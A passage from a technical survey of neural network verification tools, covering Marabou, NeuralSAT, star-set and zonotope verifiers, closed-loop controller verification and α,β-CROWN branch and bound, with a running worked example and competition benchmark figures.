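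They also showed that a query's solving time depends on how many neurons are unstable and how many wrong labels the solver can rule out in advance. Two of their digit classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to make robustness easier to prove had 121 unstable neurons per query on average and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third classifier had only 500 ReLUs but took 312 seconds, because 298 of them were unstable and the solver could not rule out any wrong labels in advance.

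For that network, they found that exactly 4.38% of the test images were either already misclassified or had an adversarial example with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and they proved the rest robust. They also ran the verifier on an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, where it hit the time limit on only 0.31% of images. That low rate is less impressive because the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, and only about 22% of the images required a completed robustness proof.

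### The worked example, with splits

If the binary variable *a* may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer problem becomes an ordinary linear program. Its constraints form the linear relaxation of the ReLU, which allows every input-output pair the neuron can produce and some that it can't.

In the network from the first section, y = h1 + h2, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and both inputs in [−1, 1]. The specification is y ≤ 2.5, so the solver looks for an input with y > 2.5. Each neuron receives a value z between −2 and 2, and the relaxation allows h to be as large as z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the 4 from interval arithmetic, but it still allows y > 2.5, so the solver has to split.

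| Case | Largest y the relaxation allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| no split | 3 | undecided |
| h1 inactive | 2 | refuted |
| h1 active | 3 | undecided, split again |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | refuted |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | refuted |

The three cases cover all inputs, and none allows y > 2.5, so the answer is UNSAT. Three cases were enough, instead of the four needed to list every combination, because "h1 inactive" required no decision about h2. The difference is small here, but in a network with 300 ReLUs, an early refutation can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

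### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou, a complete rewrite of Reluplex, appeared in 2019. Reluplex had been slowed by exchanging data with an external simplex solver, so Marabou included its own. It accepted any piecewise-linear function, not only ReLU, and used the structure of the whole network to tighten bounds. If a query timed out, Marabou could split the input region into smaller ones and run each with a longer timeout, in parallel if processors were available. With 64 processor cores, it solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries in its evaluation within two hours.

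Marabou 2.0 no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. Its replacement, DeepSoI, adds up the amounts by which neurons violate their ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total within the linear relaxation. A total of zero means the assignment is a true solution. Marabou splits next on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. In each new case, it runs bound propagation, the main technique of α,β-CROWN, before continuing the search.

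Some of Marabou 2.0's gains came from engineering. It represents a split by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding equations, and Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex solver's running time. A better data structure made one preprocessing step about 60 times faster.

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. On five robot-navigation queries that the early version had failed to solve, Marabou 2.0 found a proof in 6 to 14 minutes. But the early version was faster on some easy queries with a counterexample, in one case taking 0.1 seconds when Marabou 2.0 took 10.5.

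Marabou's constraint language is unusually flexible, which may matter more to its users than speed. A user can put conditions on hidden neurons or connect several copies of a network. To check whether a robot could get stuck in a loop, one group chained k copies of its controller and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and real robots later ran into such loops. Another group asked whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs, could get a job run earlier by misstating what it needs. They proved this impossible for most of the job profiles they examined, but found counterexamples for some.

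### NeuralSAT and clause learning

NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T), the scheme behind modern SMT solvers. DPLL is a 1960s method for checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and T stands for a "theory" such as arithmetic. One part of the solver guesses whether each logical variable is true or false, and another checks whether the guesses are consistent with the arithmetic. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use one logical variable per neuron, which is true if the neuron is active and false otherwise.

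In each round, NeuralSAT first derives what follows from its stored clauses and its guesses about which neurons are active. A clause is a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. A linear program then checks whether any input fits the guesses, and bound propagation checks whether the output could still violate the property. The bounds may also show that further neurons must be active or inactive. If no contradiction appears, NeuralSAT guesses the state of another neuron. If one does, it identifies the guesses that caused it, stores a clause that forbids this combination, and returns to an earlier guess.

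An example in the paper shows how this saves work. The solver guesses at level 3 that neuron 5 is inactive, makes two more guesses, and at level 6 guesses that neuron 1 is active. The guesses at levels 3 and 6 lead to a contradiction, regardless of those at levels 4 and 5. The solver stores the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active" and returns directly to level 3, where neuron 5 is still inactive, so the clause makes neuron 1 inactive too. The clause also rules out the same combination elsewhere in the search, whereas plain branch and bound would have to refute it each time.

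Clause learning does not help on the worked example, because the solver still checks the same three cases as before. If it first guesses that h1 is inactive, it reaches a contradiction and learns the clause "h1 is active". If it then guesses that h2 is active, it reaches another contradiction and learns "h2 is inactive". That case also fails, and since there is no guess left to undo, the solver returns UNSAT.

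Duong and colleagues tested the method on 60 hard queries they generated about image classifiers, leaving out any that two leading verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of them with restarts, which drop all its guesses but keep the learned clauses, and 38 without restarts. They argue that restarts would achieve little without clause learning, which is plausible, but they did not test a version that learned no clauses.

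They also point out that clauses in their largest network had 16 conditions on average, so each could rule out 2^62,448 combinations of active and inactive neurons. The number is correct but misleading, because a clause with 16 conditions excludes only one combination in 65,536, and many of the excluded combinations could never have occurred.

In the same study, NeuralSAT produced 137 proofs on ACAS Xu and the 2021 version of Marabou produced 138. On the larger image classifiers, Marabou solved nothing, and on one of these benchmarks it returned only errors. This does not show that clause learning gave NeuralSAT its advantage, because NeuralSAT also used a GPU and the bound propagation library behind α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses, proved all 60 of the hard queries.

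Clauses help most when they are short. A clause that lists all current guesses excludes only the case the solver has just finished, which it would not visit again anyway. *PICID* (2025) learns shorter clauses in Marabou, which did not yet have full clause learning in 2024. Marabou can produce a proof for each case it refutes. PICID traces this proof backwards to find the guesses it depends on and includes only those in the clause.

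*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps clauses from one query to the next when the new query narrows the earlier one. A combination that was impossible in a large input region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it, so the old clauses remain valid. A SAT solver, which handles purely logical formulas, checks the current guesses against the old clauses and discards cases that the clauses rule out. This could help in searching for the largest region in which a network is robust, which takes many nearly identical queries.

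### Where these methods slow down

All these solvers slow down when many neurons are unstable, because each unstable neuron may require a split. Deep networks make this worse, because loose bounds in one layer lead to looser bounds in the next.

Splitting the input region instead works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an image has hundreds or thousands. When Marabou divides a query among several processors, by default it splits the inputs only if there are ten or fewer.

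The time needed for each case also matters. Simplex runs its steps in sequence, which suits a GPU poorly, whereas bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications and can process many cases at once. In the 2023 competition, Marabou solved 594 instances, more than any other tool without GPU support, while α,β-CROWN solved 721. Wu and colleagues acknowledged the gap, which was widest on larger networks, and planned to add GPU support. Exact solvers are still useful on small networks. In the paper by Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team reports that its verifier uses a mixed-integer encoding for these networks, with bounds from its own bound propagation.

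NeuralSAT entered the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Ladner and colleagues list Marabou as an entrant, although Wu co-authored both reports. One of the eight teams that submitted tools in 2025 withdrew during the evaluation, but the report does not name it. Marabou's developers do not appear to have publicly explained its absence.

They are still working on Marabou. Barrett, Katz, Omri Isac and Idan Refaeli contributed to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which shortens the proofs Marabou produces, and the slides of a *Marabou Tutorial* for a 2026 event explain how to install it. The group may prefer to work on proofs and new applications rather than compete on speed with tools that run on GPUs, but this is a guess based on what it has published.

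## Set-based verifiers: ERAN, NNV, nnenum, CORA and PyRAT

A set-based verifier computes a set containing every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs. If the whole set meets the output condition, the property holds. A solver, by contrast, searches for a single input that violates the property. Program analysts call the set-based approach abstract interpretation, and control engineers call it reachability analysis.

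A set-based verifier encloses the inputs in a shape that takes few numbers to describe, such as a box, and then computes what each layer does to the shape. If the result no longer has a suitable form, the verifier replaces it with a slightly larger shape that does. The method is sound as long as each new shape contains everything the layer can produce from the previous one. But the final shape may contain outputs that the network cannot produce, and these can prevent the verifier from proving a true property.

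### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

A tighter shape usually takes more computation, but it can prove properties that a looser one can't. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) illustrates this with the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, which can have slanted sides, contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. The example then maps each point (x1, x2) to (2·x1 − x2, x2) and checks whether the first coordinate can fall below −2. It can't for any of the four original points, but the box also contains (0, 3), which maps to a first coordinate of −3, so only the zonotope and the polyhedron are tight enough for the proof.

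A zonotope is a set of the form

{ c + ε1·g1 + … + εm·gm : every εi lies in [−1, 1] }

Here c is the centre, and the vectors g1 to gm, called generators, give the directions in which the set extends. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the generators by its weights and adds its constants to the centre, without losing precision. The range of a coordinate is also easy to compute, as the centre's value plus or minus the sum of the generators' absolute values in that coordinate.

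ReLU does cause a loss, because it bends the set. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues enclose the output h by

h = λ·z + μ + μ·ε, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l))

where ε is a new variable in [−1, 1]. In a plot of h against z, this is a parallelogram around the bent line of the ReLU, with the slope that makes its area as small as possible.

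In the worked example, both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5, and ReLU(z) lies within 0.5z + 0.5 ± 0.5. This gives

h1 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3
h2 = 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4
y = h1 + h2 = x1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4

so y lies in [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2]. The upper limit is better than the 4 from interval arithmetic, because both neurons refer to the same x2 and it cancels. The lower limit is worse than interval arithmetic's 0, because the parallelogram includes negative values that no ReLU can return. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the zonotope does not prove the claim y ≤ 2.5.

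### ETH Zurich's ERAN

Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich had handled ReLU less efficiently in AI2. Their program cut the zonotope in two at z = 0, applied the ReLU to each part and enclosed both results in a new zonotope. Even so, it proved robustness properties of an image classifier with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took minutes while Reluplex took hours. The properties were fairly narrow, however, because they allowed only nearly white pixels to become brighter. In one example, these were 84 of the image's 784 pixels.

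DeepZ, the verifier in which Singh and colleagues introduced the parallelogram, was faster and more precise. It also handled smooth activation functions and allowed for rounding errors. The developers trained a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons to make robustness proofs easier. On this network, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, taking 133 seconds each on average. On a smaller network trained in the same way, it proved 97% for changes of up to 0.1 but only 37% for up to 0.3. DeepZ is incomplete, so these figures don't show how many of the remaining images had adversarial examples.

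The group collected its methods in ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. DeepPoly, published in 2019, replaced zonotopes with linear lower and upper bounds for each neuron. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combined fast enclosures with mixed-integer programming to make the results more precise. PRIMA later enclosed several neurons together, which captures relations between them that separate enclosures miss. MN-BaB, the group's 2022 competition entry, combined such joint constraints with branch and bound.

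No ETH Zurich tool was among the entrants in 2025 or 2026, but other groups have adopted some of the ideas behind ERAN. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, for example, the nnenum team mentions adding bounds similar to DeepPoly's.

### Star sets

Vanderbilt University's NNV and Stony Brook University's nnenum use star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as

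{ c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm : P·α ≤ q }

The centre and the vectors work as in a zonotope, and P·α ≤ q is a set of linear inequalities on the coefficients α1 to αm. If the inequalities require only that each coefficient lie in [−1, 1], the star is a zonotope. Additional inequalities let a star represent any bounded polyhedron, and linear layers leave all the inequalities unchanged.

They also let a verifier apply ReLU exactly, by splitting. If a neuron's input z can be positive or negative, the verifier makes two copies of the star. It adds z ≥ 0 to one copy and leaves the neuron's value unchanged. It adds z ≤ 0 to the other and sets the value to zero. In the worked example, the first neuron divides the input square along the line x1 + x2 = 0, and the second divides each half along x1 − x2 = 0. The outputs of the four resulting stars together fill exactly [0, 2], which proves y ≤ 2.5.

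However, the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. Finding the range of a star's coordinate also requires a linear program, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum. In practice many of the possible stars are empty, and the verifier drops them. *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed Forward* (2019), an early paper on NNV, represents the exact output sets of ACAS Xu networks with tens to hundreds of polyhedra, far fewer than the 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons. The number of stars a network needs depends on the input region. The second ACAS Xu property has a wide input region, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that an exact star analysis of this property timed out on three networks.

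An exact analysis can find all the counterexamples to a claim, whereas a solver would normally stop after finding one. Each star includes a record of the inputs it came from, so adding the condition for a violation to its inequalities gives all the counterexamples in that star. If the claim in the worked example were y ≤ 1.9, every input with x1 above 0.95 in the star where both neurons are active would be a counterexample.

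The verifier can also keep a single star and give up exactness. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* describes both methods. The single star encloses each ReLU with the linear relaxation from the previous section, a triangle that lies inside the zonotope's parallelogram. On the worked example this gives [0, 3], which excludes the impossible negative values but still can't prove the claim.

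### NNV, n2v and nnenum

NNV covers an unusually wide range of networks. The first version handled ordinary networks, convolutional networks and controllers, and the second added recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. The third, from 2026, also accepts video and graph-structured data. Tumlin and colleagues use the same star-set definition for all of these and change only what the vectors represent.

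In one variant, the vectors describe uncertain weights instead of uncertain inputs. This is useful for checking networks that have been compressed by rounding their weights. Tumlin and colleagues allowed the weights in one layer of a digit classifier to change by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV proved that 69 of 100 test images would keep their classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The variant slows down when the affected layer is wide or when several layers change at once.

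In the competition, NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose star enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally the exact analysis where feasible. It can also use a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

In 2026 the Vanderbilt group also entered n2v, a Python rewrite of NNV. According to the team's description in Ladner and colleagues, they wanted to make the tool easier to adopt for users of PyTorch, the common machine learning library. Unlike NNV, n2v does not require a MATLAB licence.

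Stanley Bak's nnenum also mixes exact and approximate analysis, but it chooses between them during the search, trying a fast enclosure first and splitting a neuron only if the enclosure is too loose. Bak's slides, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, explain that neither splitting nor a single enclosure is always best, and that choosing between them is difficult. The paper *nnenum*, which describes the tool's main optimisations, reports that in 2020 the tool beat all others on the small networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

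nnenum runs only on CPUs, which is a disadvantage on large networks. In 2026 its developers also entered vibecheck, which they wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It combines zonotopes and star sets with bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It came second in the competition, well ahead of nnenum.

### CORA and PyRAT

The Technical University of Munich's CORA and CEA-List's PyRAT mainly use zonotopes. Both compensate for the precision lost at each ReLU by splitting the query into smaller ones. In the worked example, cutting the input square into quarters lowers the zonotope's upper limit for y to 2.5 in the two quarters where x1 is positive and to 1 in the other two, which is barely enough to prove the claim. Cutting it into halves would leave the limit at about 2.67, which is too high.

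CORA can split both the input region and individual neurons, and it processes many zonotopes at once on a GPU. It also works backwards from the output condition to narrow down where a counterexample could be, so it can discard parts of the input region without splitting them further. The Munich group uses the same zonotope computations to train networks that are easier to verify.

PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks. Its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks and, when it runs on a CPU, sound despite rounding errors. In 2026 they added support for properties that involve several networks. Zonotopes suit such properties because two networks' outputs can depend on the same variables ε, so the terms they share cancel when PyRAT compares the outputs. PyRAT is closed-source, but researchers can get a free licence.

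### Why control engineers already had these methods

In a simple linear control system, the next state is A·x + B·u, where x is the current state and u is the control command. To find every state the system might reach, an engineer multiplies a set of states by A and adds a set of commands multiplied by B. A network layer needs much the same operations, followed by the nonlinear step.

In 2005, Antoine Girard proposed using zonotopes to compute the reachable states of linear systems. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), whose experiments use CORA, cites this work and gives the usual reason for choosing zonotopes, which is that linear maps, interval bounds and sums of sets take little computation. Work on star sets at Vanderbilt also involved control from early on. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues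 used them to search for the starting conditions from which a system with a learned controller stays safe.

### Verifying a network that steers a system

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single decision. A proof that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" does not show that the two aircraft will miss each other. That depends on how the aircraft move and on all the advisories that follow. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence, in which each output changes the system's state and the new state becomes the next input. A typical tool repeats three steps:

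1. Pass the set of possible states through the network to get the possible commands.
2. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the system can reach before the network's next decision.
3. Check these states against the specification, and start again from the set at the end of the period.

Any over-approximation in one round carries over into the next, so the sets can grow quickly. The tool also has to keep track of which command belongs to which state. If it kept only separate ranges for states and commands, the analysis would include a car that is close to the one in front but accelerates as if the road were clear. CORA therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the variables ε can be multiplied together, and some other tools use polynomials with an error term.

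The yearly competition for such systems is a category of ARCH-COMP, part of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, without ranking the tools. One benchmark is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the controller, which makes a decision every tenth of a second, has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. The starting distance ranges from 79 to 100 metres, and both speeds can vary slightly. All four tools proved that the controller keeps a safe distance under these conditions.

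Three of the tools model the controller as holding each command until its next decision. These are their times on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
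| Spacecraft docking | not proved | no result | not proved |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, so the large difference in CORA's times comes from how they were trained. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously, which can change the answer. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved the property. Both results can be correct because they apply to different systems.

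In a benchmark related to ACAS Xu, the verification result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. An aircraft descends towards another one about 130 feet below, and a set of networks advises the pilot. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay far enough apart for an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second if the pilot always chooses the middle one of the permitted accelerations. They found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The original specification covers every possible sequence of choices, but the tools checked only these fixed strategies.

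Spacecraft docking remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to a nonlinear condition, a speed limit that depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target. That may not be the only cause, since CORA's sets also grew uncontrollably while its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach did prove the property when it halved the range of starting speeds.

The controllers in this category have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers that some of the same groups verify in isolation. The 2026 benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the four tools solved essentially the same instances in both years. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026, although three of its developers are listed first on the 2026 report.

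## Bound propagation with branch and bound: α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its inputs. If these bounds are too loose to settle a query, it splits the query into cases and bounds each one.

Huan Zhang leads the development of α,β-CROWN at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The work goes back to a 2018 paper on a method called CROWN. Zhang, then at UCLA, wrote it during an internship at IBM Research with co-authors from IBM, MIT and UCLA. Kaidi Xu of Northeastern University, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana of Columbia University and Zhouxing Shi of Tsinghua University joined for the 2020 and 2021 papers. Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen later co-wrote a paper on a method called BICCOS, which is probably why that university appears in the competition's list of participants.

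### Two lines around a ReLU

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with z between l and u, where l is below 0 and u above. Bound propagation encloses the output h between two lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α in [0, 1]

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies on or above the graph because the graph is convex. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It lies on or below the graph because α is between 0 and 1, so αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Stable neurons are already linear and need no relaxation.

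An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the two lines parallel by setting α to u/(u − l), which gives the same parallelogram as ETH Zurich's DeepZ. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lower line's slope separately for each neuron. It sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On networks with up to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN proved robustness against changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, in roughly twice the time. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which it encloses with tangents and chords.

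ETH's DeepPoly, published a year after CROWN, relaxes a ReLU in practically the same way. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CROWN and DeepPoly as the tightest of the efficient methods that relax one neuron at a time.

### Backward substitution

To turn these lines into a bound on the whole network, CROWN works from the output back to the inputs. For an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

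1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each value by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the values one layer earlier. Substitute these sums and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain. Then set each input to the end of its range that gives the larger result.

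Step 2 requires the bounds l and u for every neuron. CROWN gets them by treating each hidden neuron as an output in turn, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³.

In the worked example, y is the sum of h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2]. The upper line is then z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

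which is at most 3. As with the zonotope, x2 cancels, so the bound is better than the 4 from interval arithmetic. The solver's linear relaxation gave 3 too, but backward substitution gets there with additions and multiplications alone.

For some years, researchers had to derive and program these steps by hand for each type of network. Xu and colleagues automated them in the auto_LiRPA library, which is still the basis of α,β-CROWN. The library works on the computational graph, the record of operations that machine learning software also uses to compute gradients. It goes through this graph backwards and adds up the coefficients wherever several later operations use the same value.

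This made it possible to bound architectures such as the Transformer, the network behind today's language models. Xu and colleagues tested a small Transformer that classified sentences as positive or negative, allowing one word to be swapped for a synonym. With interval arithmetic, they could prove that the network still classified the sentence correctly for only 0.6% of the test set, compared with 65% using linear bounds. With up to six swaps, linear bounds still worked for 39%. On an LSTM, an older kind of language network, they could prove nothing with linear bounds unless the network had been trained for robustness.

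### Choosing α by gradient

CROWN's rule for α is not always a good one. In the worked example, using the same α for both neurons gives

y ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1

which can be as low as −2α. Since u equals |l|, CROWN sets α to 1 and gets a lower bound of −2. With α = 0, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. The line that fits a single neuron most closely can therefore be a poor choice for the output.

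*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts every α by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each value a little in the direction that raises the lower bound. The process can stop before it converges, because any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The method is now known as α-CROWN.

If the neurons' limits l and u are fixed, the best possible α gives exactly the bound that a linear program would. A linear program has to take these limits as given, but the limits of later neurons depend on the slopes chosen in earlier layers, so α-CROWN can also tighten them by gradient ascent. It can therefore produce a tighter bound than a linear program built on the initial limits, in a tenth to a hundredth of the time.

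### Branch and bound on a GPU

If the bound is still too loose to prove the property, the verifier uses branch and bound, which Bunel and colleagues had identified in 2018 as the scheme behind several solver-based verifiers. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole query. It bounds each case and removes those in which the bound proves the property. If it finds a counterexample in one of the others, it stops and returns SAT. Otherwise it splits a case in two, either by making an unstable neuron active in one half and inactive in the other, or by dividing the range of an input. When no open cases remain, it returns UNSAT.

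For the claim y ≤ 2.5, the search ends with the same three cases as the solver, each with an upper bound of 2, but a computer can work through cases faster this way. All cases share the network's weights and differ only in their limits and splits, so a GPU can bound a few hundred in one pass. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 or 400.

They compared their verifier with BaBSR, which chooses neurons by a similar rule but bounds each case with a linear program. On the deepest of three image classifiers, the average time fell from 2,855 to 82 seconds, and the share of queries that timed out after an hour fell from 54% to 1.6%. On the hard queries for the smallest classifier, the new verifier examined an average of 96,755 cases, while BaBSR examined 1,843.

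A good part of this gain probably came from moving to GPUs rather than from α itself. Another GPU method that doesn't use linear programs, by Bunel and colleagues, took about as long on those hard queries (628 seconds against 634), though it was nearly three times slower on the deepest network.

### What β adds

When CROWN splits a neuron, it replaces the ReLU with 0 or z but does not enforce the condition that defines the case. It may therefore compute bounds for a case that no input can reach, for example because two splits contradict each other. Xu and colleagues showed that this makes the search incomplete even after it has split every neuron, so they solved a linear program whenever the search could make no further progress.

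Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to keep the condition without a linear program. Suppose z lies in [−1, 1], and the task is to bound z from above in the branch where z ≤ 0. The range alone gives a bound of 1. For any β ≥ 0, however, −βz cannot be negative in this branch, so

z ≤ z − βz = (1 − β)z

Over [−1, 1], the right-hand side is at most |1 − β|. With β = 0 the bound is still 1, with β = 0.5 it is 0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0, the correct answer.

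β is a Lagrange multiplier. Each split neuron in a network has its own, and the verifier adds its term to the coefficients during backward substitution. This takes little more computation than CROWN, and gradient steps can adjust all the α and β values together. The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. If the condition were z ≤ −2, which no z in the range meets, increasing β would push the upper bound down without limit, and the verifier could discard the case.

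Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, and l and u fixed, the result matches that of a linear program that includes all the split conditions. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks.

They tested it on 100 queries for each of three image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per query. The figures are average times in seconds. The times for the first two verifiers come from their developers, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap.

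| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with linear programs | 2,368 | 2,871 | 2,751 |
| α-CROWN | 695 | 496 | 106 |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's rule for splitting | 226 | 118 | 6.1 |
| β-CROWN, better rule for splitting | 118 | 78 | 5.7 |

BaBSR's rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A better rule takes the few most promising neurons, tries splitting each one using bound propagation, and keeps the best split. On the Base network, β-CROWN with this better rule processed about 1,800 cases per second, while BaBSR processed fewer than 0.5 per second.

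These experiments all used ReLU networks. A later extension, GenBaB, applies branch and bound to other nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid. It can split a function's input range at points other than zero. Each part of a split sigmoid covers a narrower range, so the two enclosing lines fit more closely, although the function is still nonlinear there.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of α improves the upper bound of 3 in the worked example, although the true maximum is 2. The upper line has no free slope, and even solving a linear program exactly gives 3. In 2019, Salman and colleagues described this limit in general and called it the convex relaxation barrier. Methods that relax each neuron separately all approximate the same kind of convex problem, and even the best solution to that problem can be far from the true value. The barrier also applies to α-CROWN, because solving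 a linear program for every neuron in turn would give bounds at least as tight.

One reply is to relax several neurons together. In the worked example, every permitted input satisfies

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

and this inequality immediately gives the correct bound of 2. Neither neuron's own relaxation implies it. The methods kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA look for such joint constraints.

Branching also gets past the barrier, because a split neuron needs no relaxation. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The table gives the certified accuracy, the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves local robustness.

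| Method | Five layers of 100 neurons | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| kPoly | 44.1 | 34.7 |
| OptC2V | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| PRIMA | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| β-CROWN with branching | 69.9 | 72.7 |
| Upper limit, from attacks | 84.2 | 73.2 |

β-CROWN was also faster than all three joint methods on both networks. On the first network, however, it had help from a mixed-integer solver, which computed some of the limits for hidden neurons before the branching began.

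Semidefinite programming, a more powerful kind of convex optimisation, can also capture relations between neurons, but it is very slow. On another digit classifier, a semidefinite method called SDP-FO reached a certified accuracy of 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN reached 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image. The barrier is real, but in these experiments splitting many times with a loose, fast relaxation worked better than computing a tight one.

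### Cutting planes

Joint constraints can also make each case easier to settle during the search. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality, such as h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to arbitrary cuts by giving each a multiplier, much like β. It obtains the cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which generates them as part of its own solving process.

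Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) compared GCP-CROWN with β-CROWN in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. On oval22, a competition benchmark of 30 instances, GCP-CROWN proved 25 and β-CROWN proved 20. GCP-CROWN had no advantage over β-CROWN on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, where the mixed-integer solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts.

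Their own method, BICCOS, derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved. Let a1 be 1 if neuron 1 is active and 0 if it is inactive, and define a3 in the same way for neuron 3. If the property holds whenever both neurons are inactive, then any counterexample must satisfy

a1 + a3 ≥ 1

NeuralSAT would store the same fact as a clause, but a linear inequality can also tighten the relaxation before the search has split either neuron.

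In an ordinary search, though, this cut doesn't help, because the search has already split on these two neurons and every case still open satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the proof and checking whether the bound still holds. If having neuron 3 inactive is enough on its own, the cut becomes a3 ≥ 1, which helps in other branches. BICCOS also explores several shallow search trees before the main search, because a cut found in one is valid in all of them.

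On benchmarks of large image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues proved 125 CIFAR-100 instances with BICCOS, compared with 119 for β-CROWN, and 140 Tiny ImageNet instances, compared with 135.

### Clipping the input region

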